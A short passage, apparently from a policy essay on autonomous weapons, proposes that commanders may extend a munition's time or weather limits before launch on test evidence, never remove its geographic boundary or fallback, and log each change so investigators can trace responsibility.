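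A workable rule could let commanders extend a limit on running time or rainfall if they have test results from conditions just beyond it, but not remove the geographic boundary or the requirement for a safe fallback. A munition out of contact cannot receive a waiver in flight, so the commander has to make any exception before launch by changing the limits in its mission settings. The settings could record who changed each limit, on what evidence, and when the change expires. If the munition later hits a tractor, investigators could see whether it had left its original domain and who had allowed it to continue.
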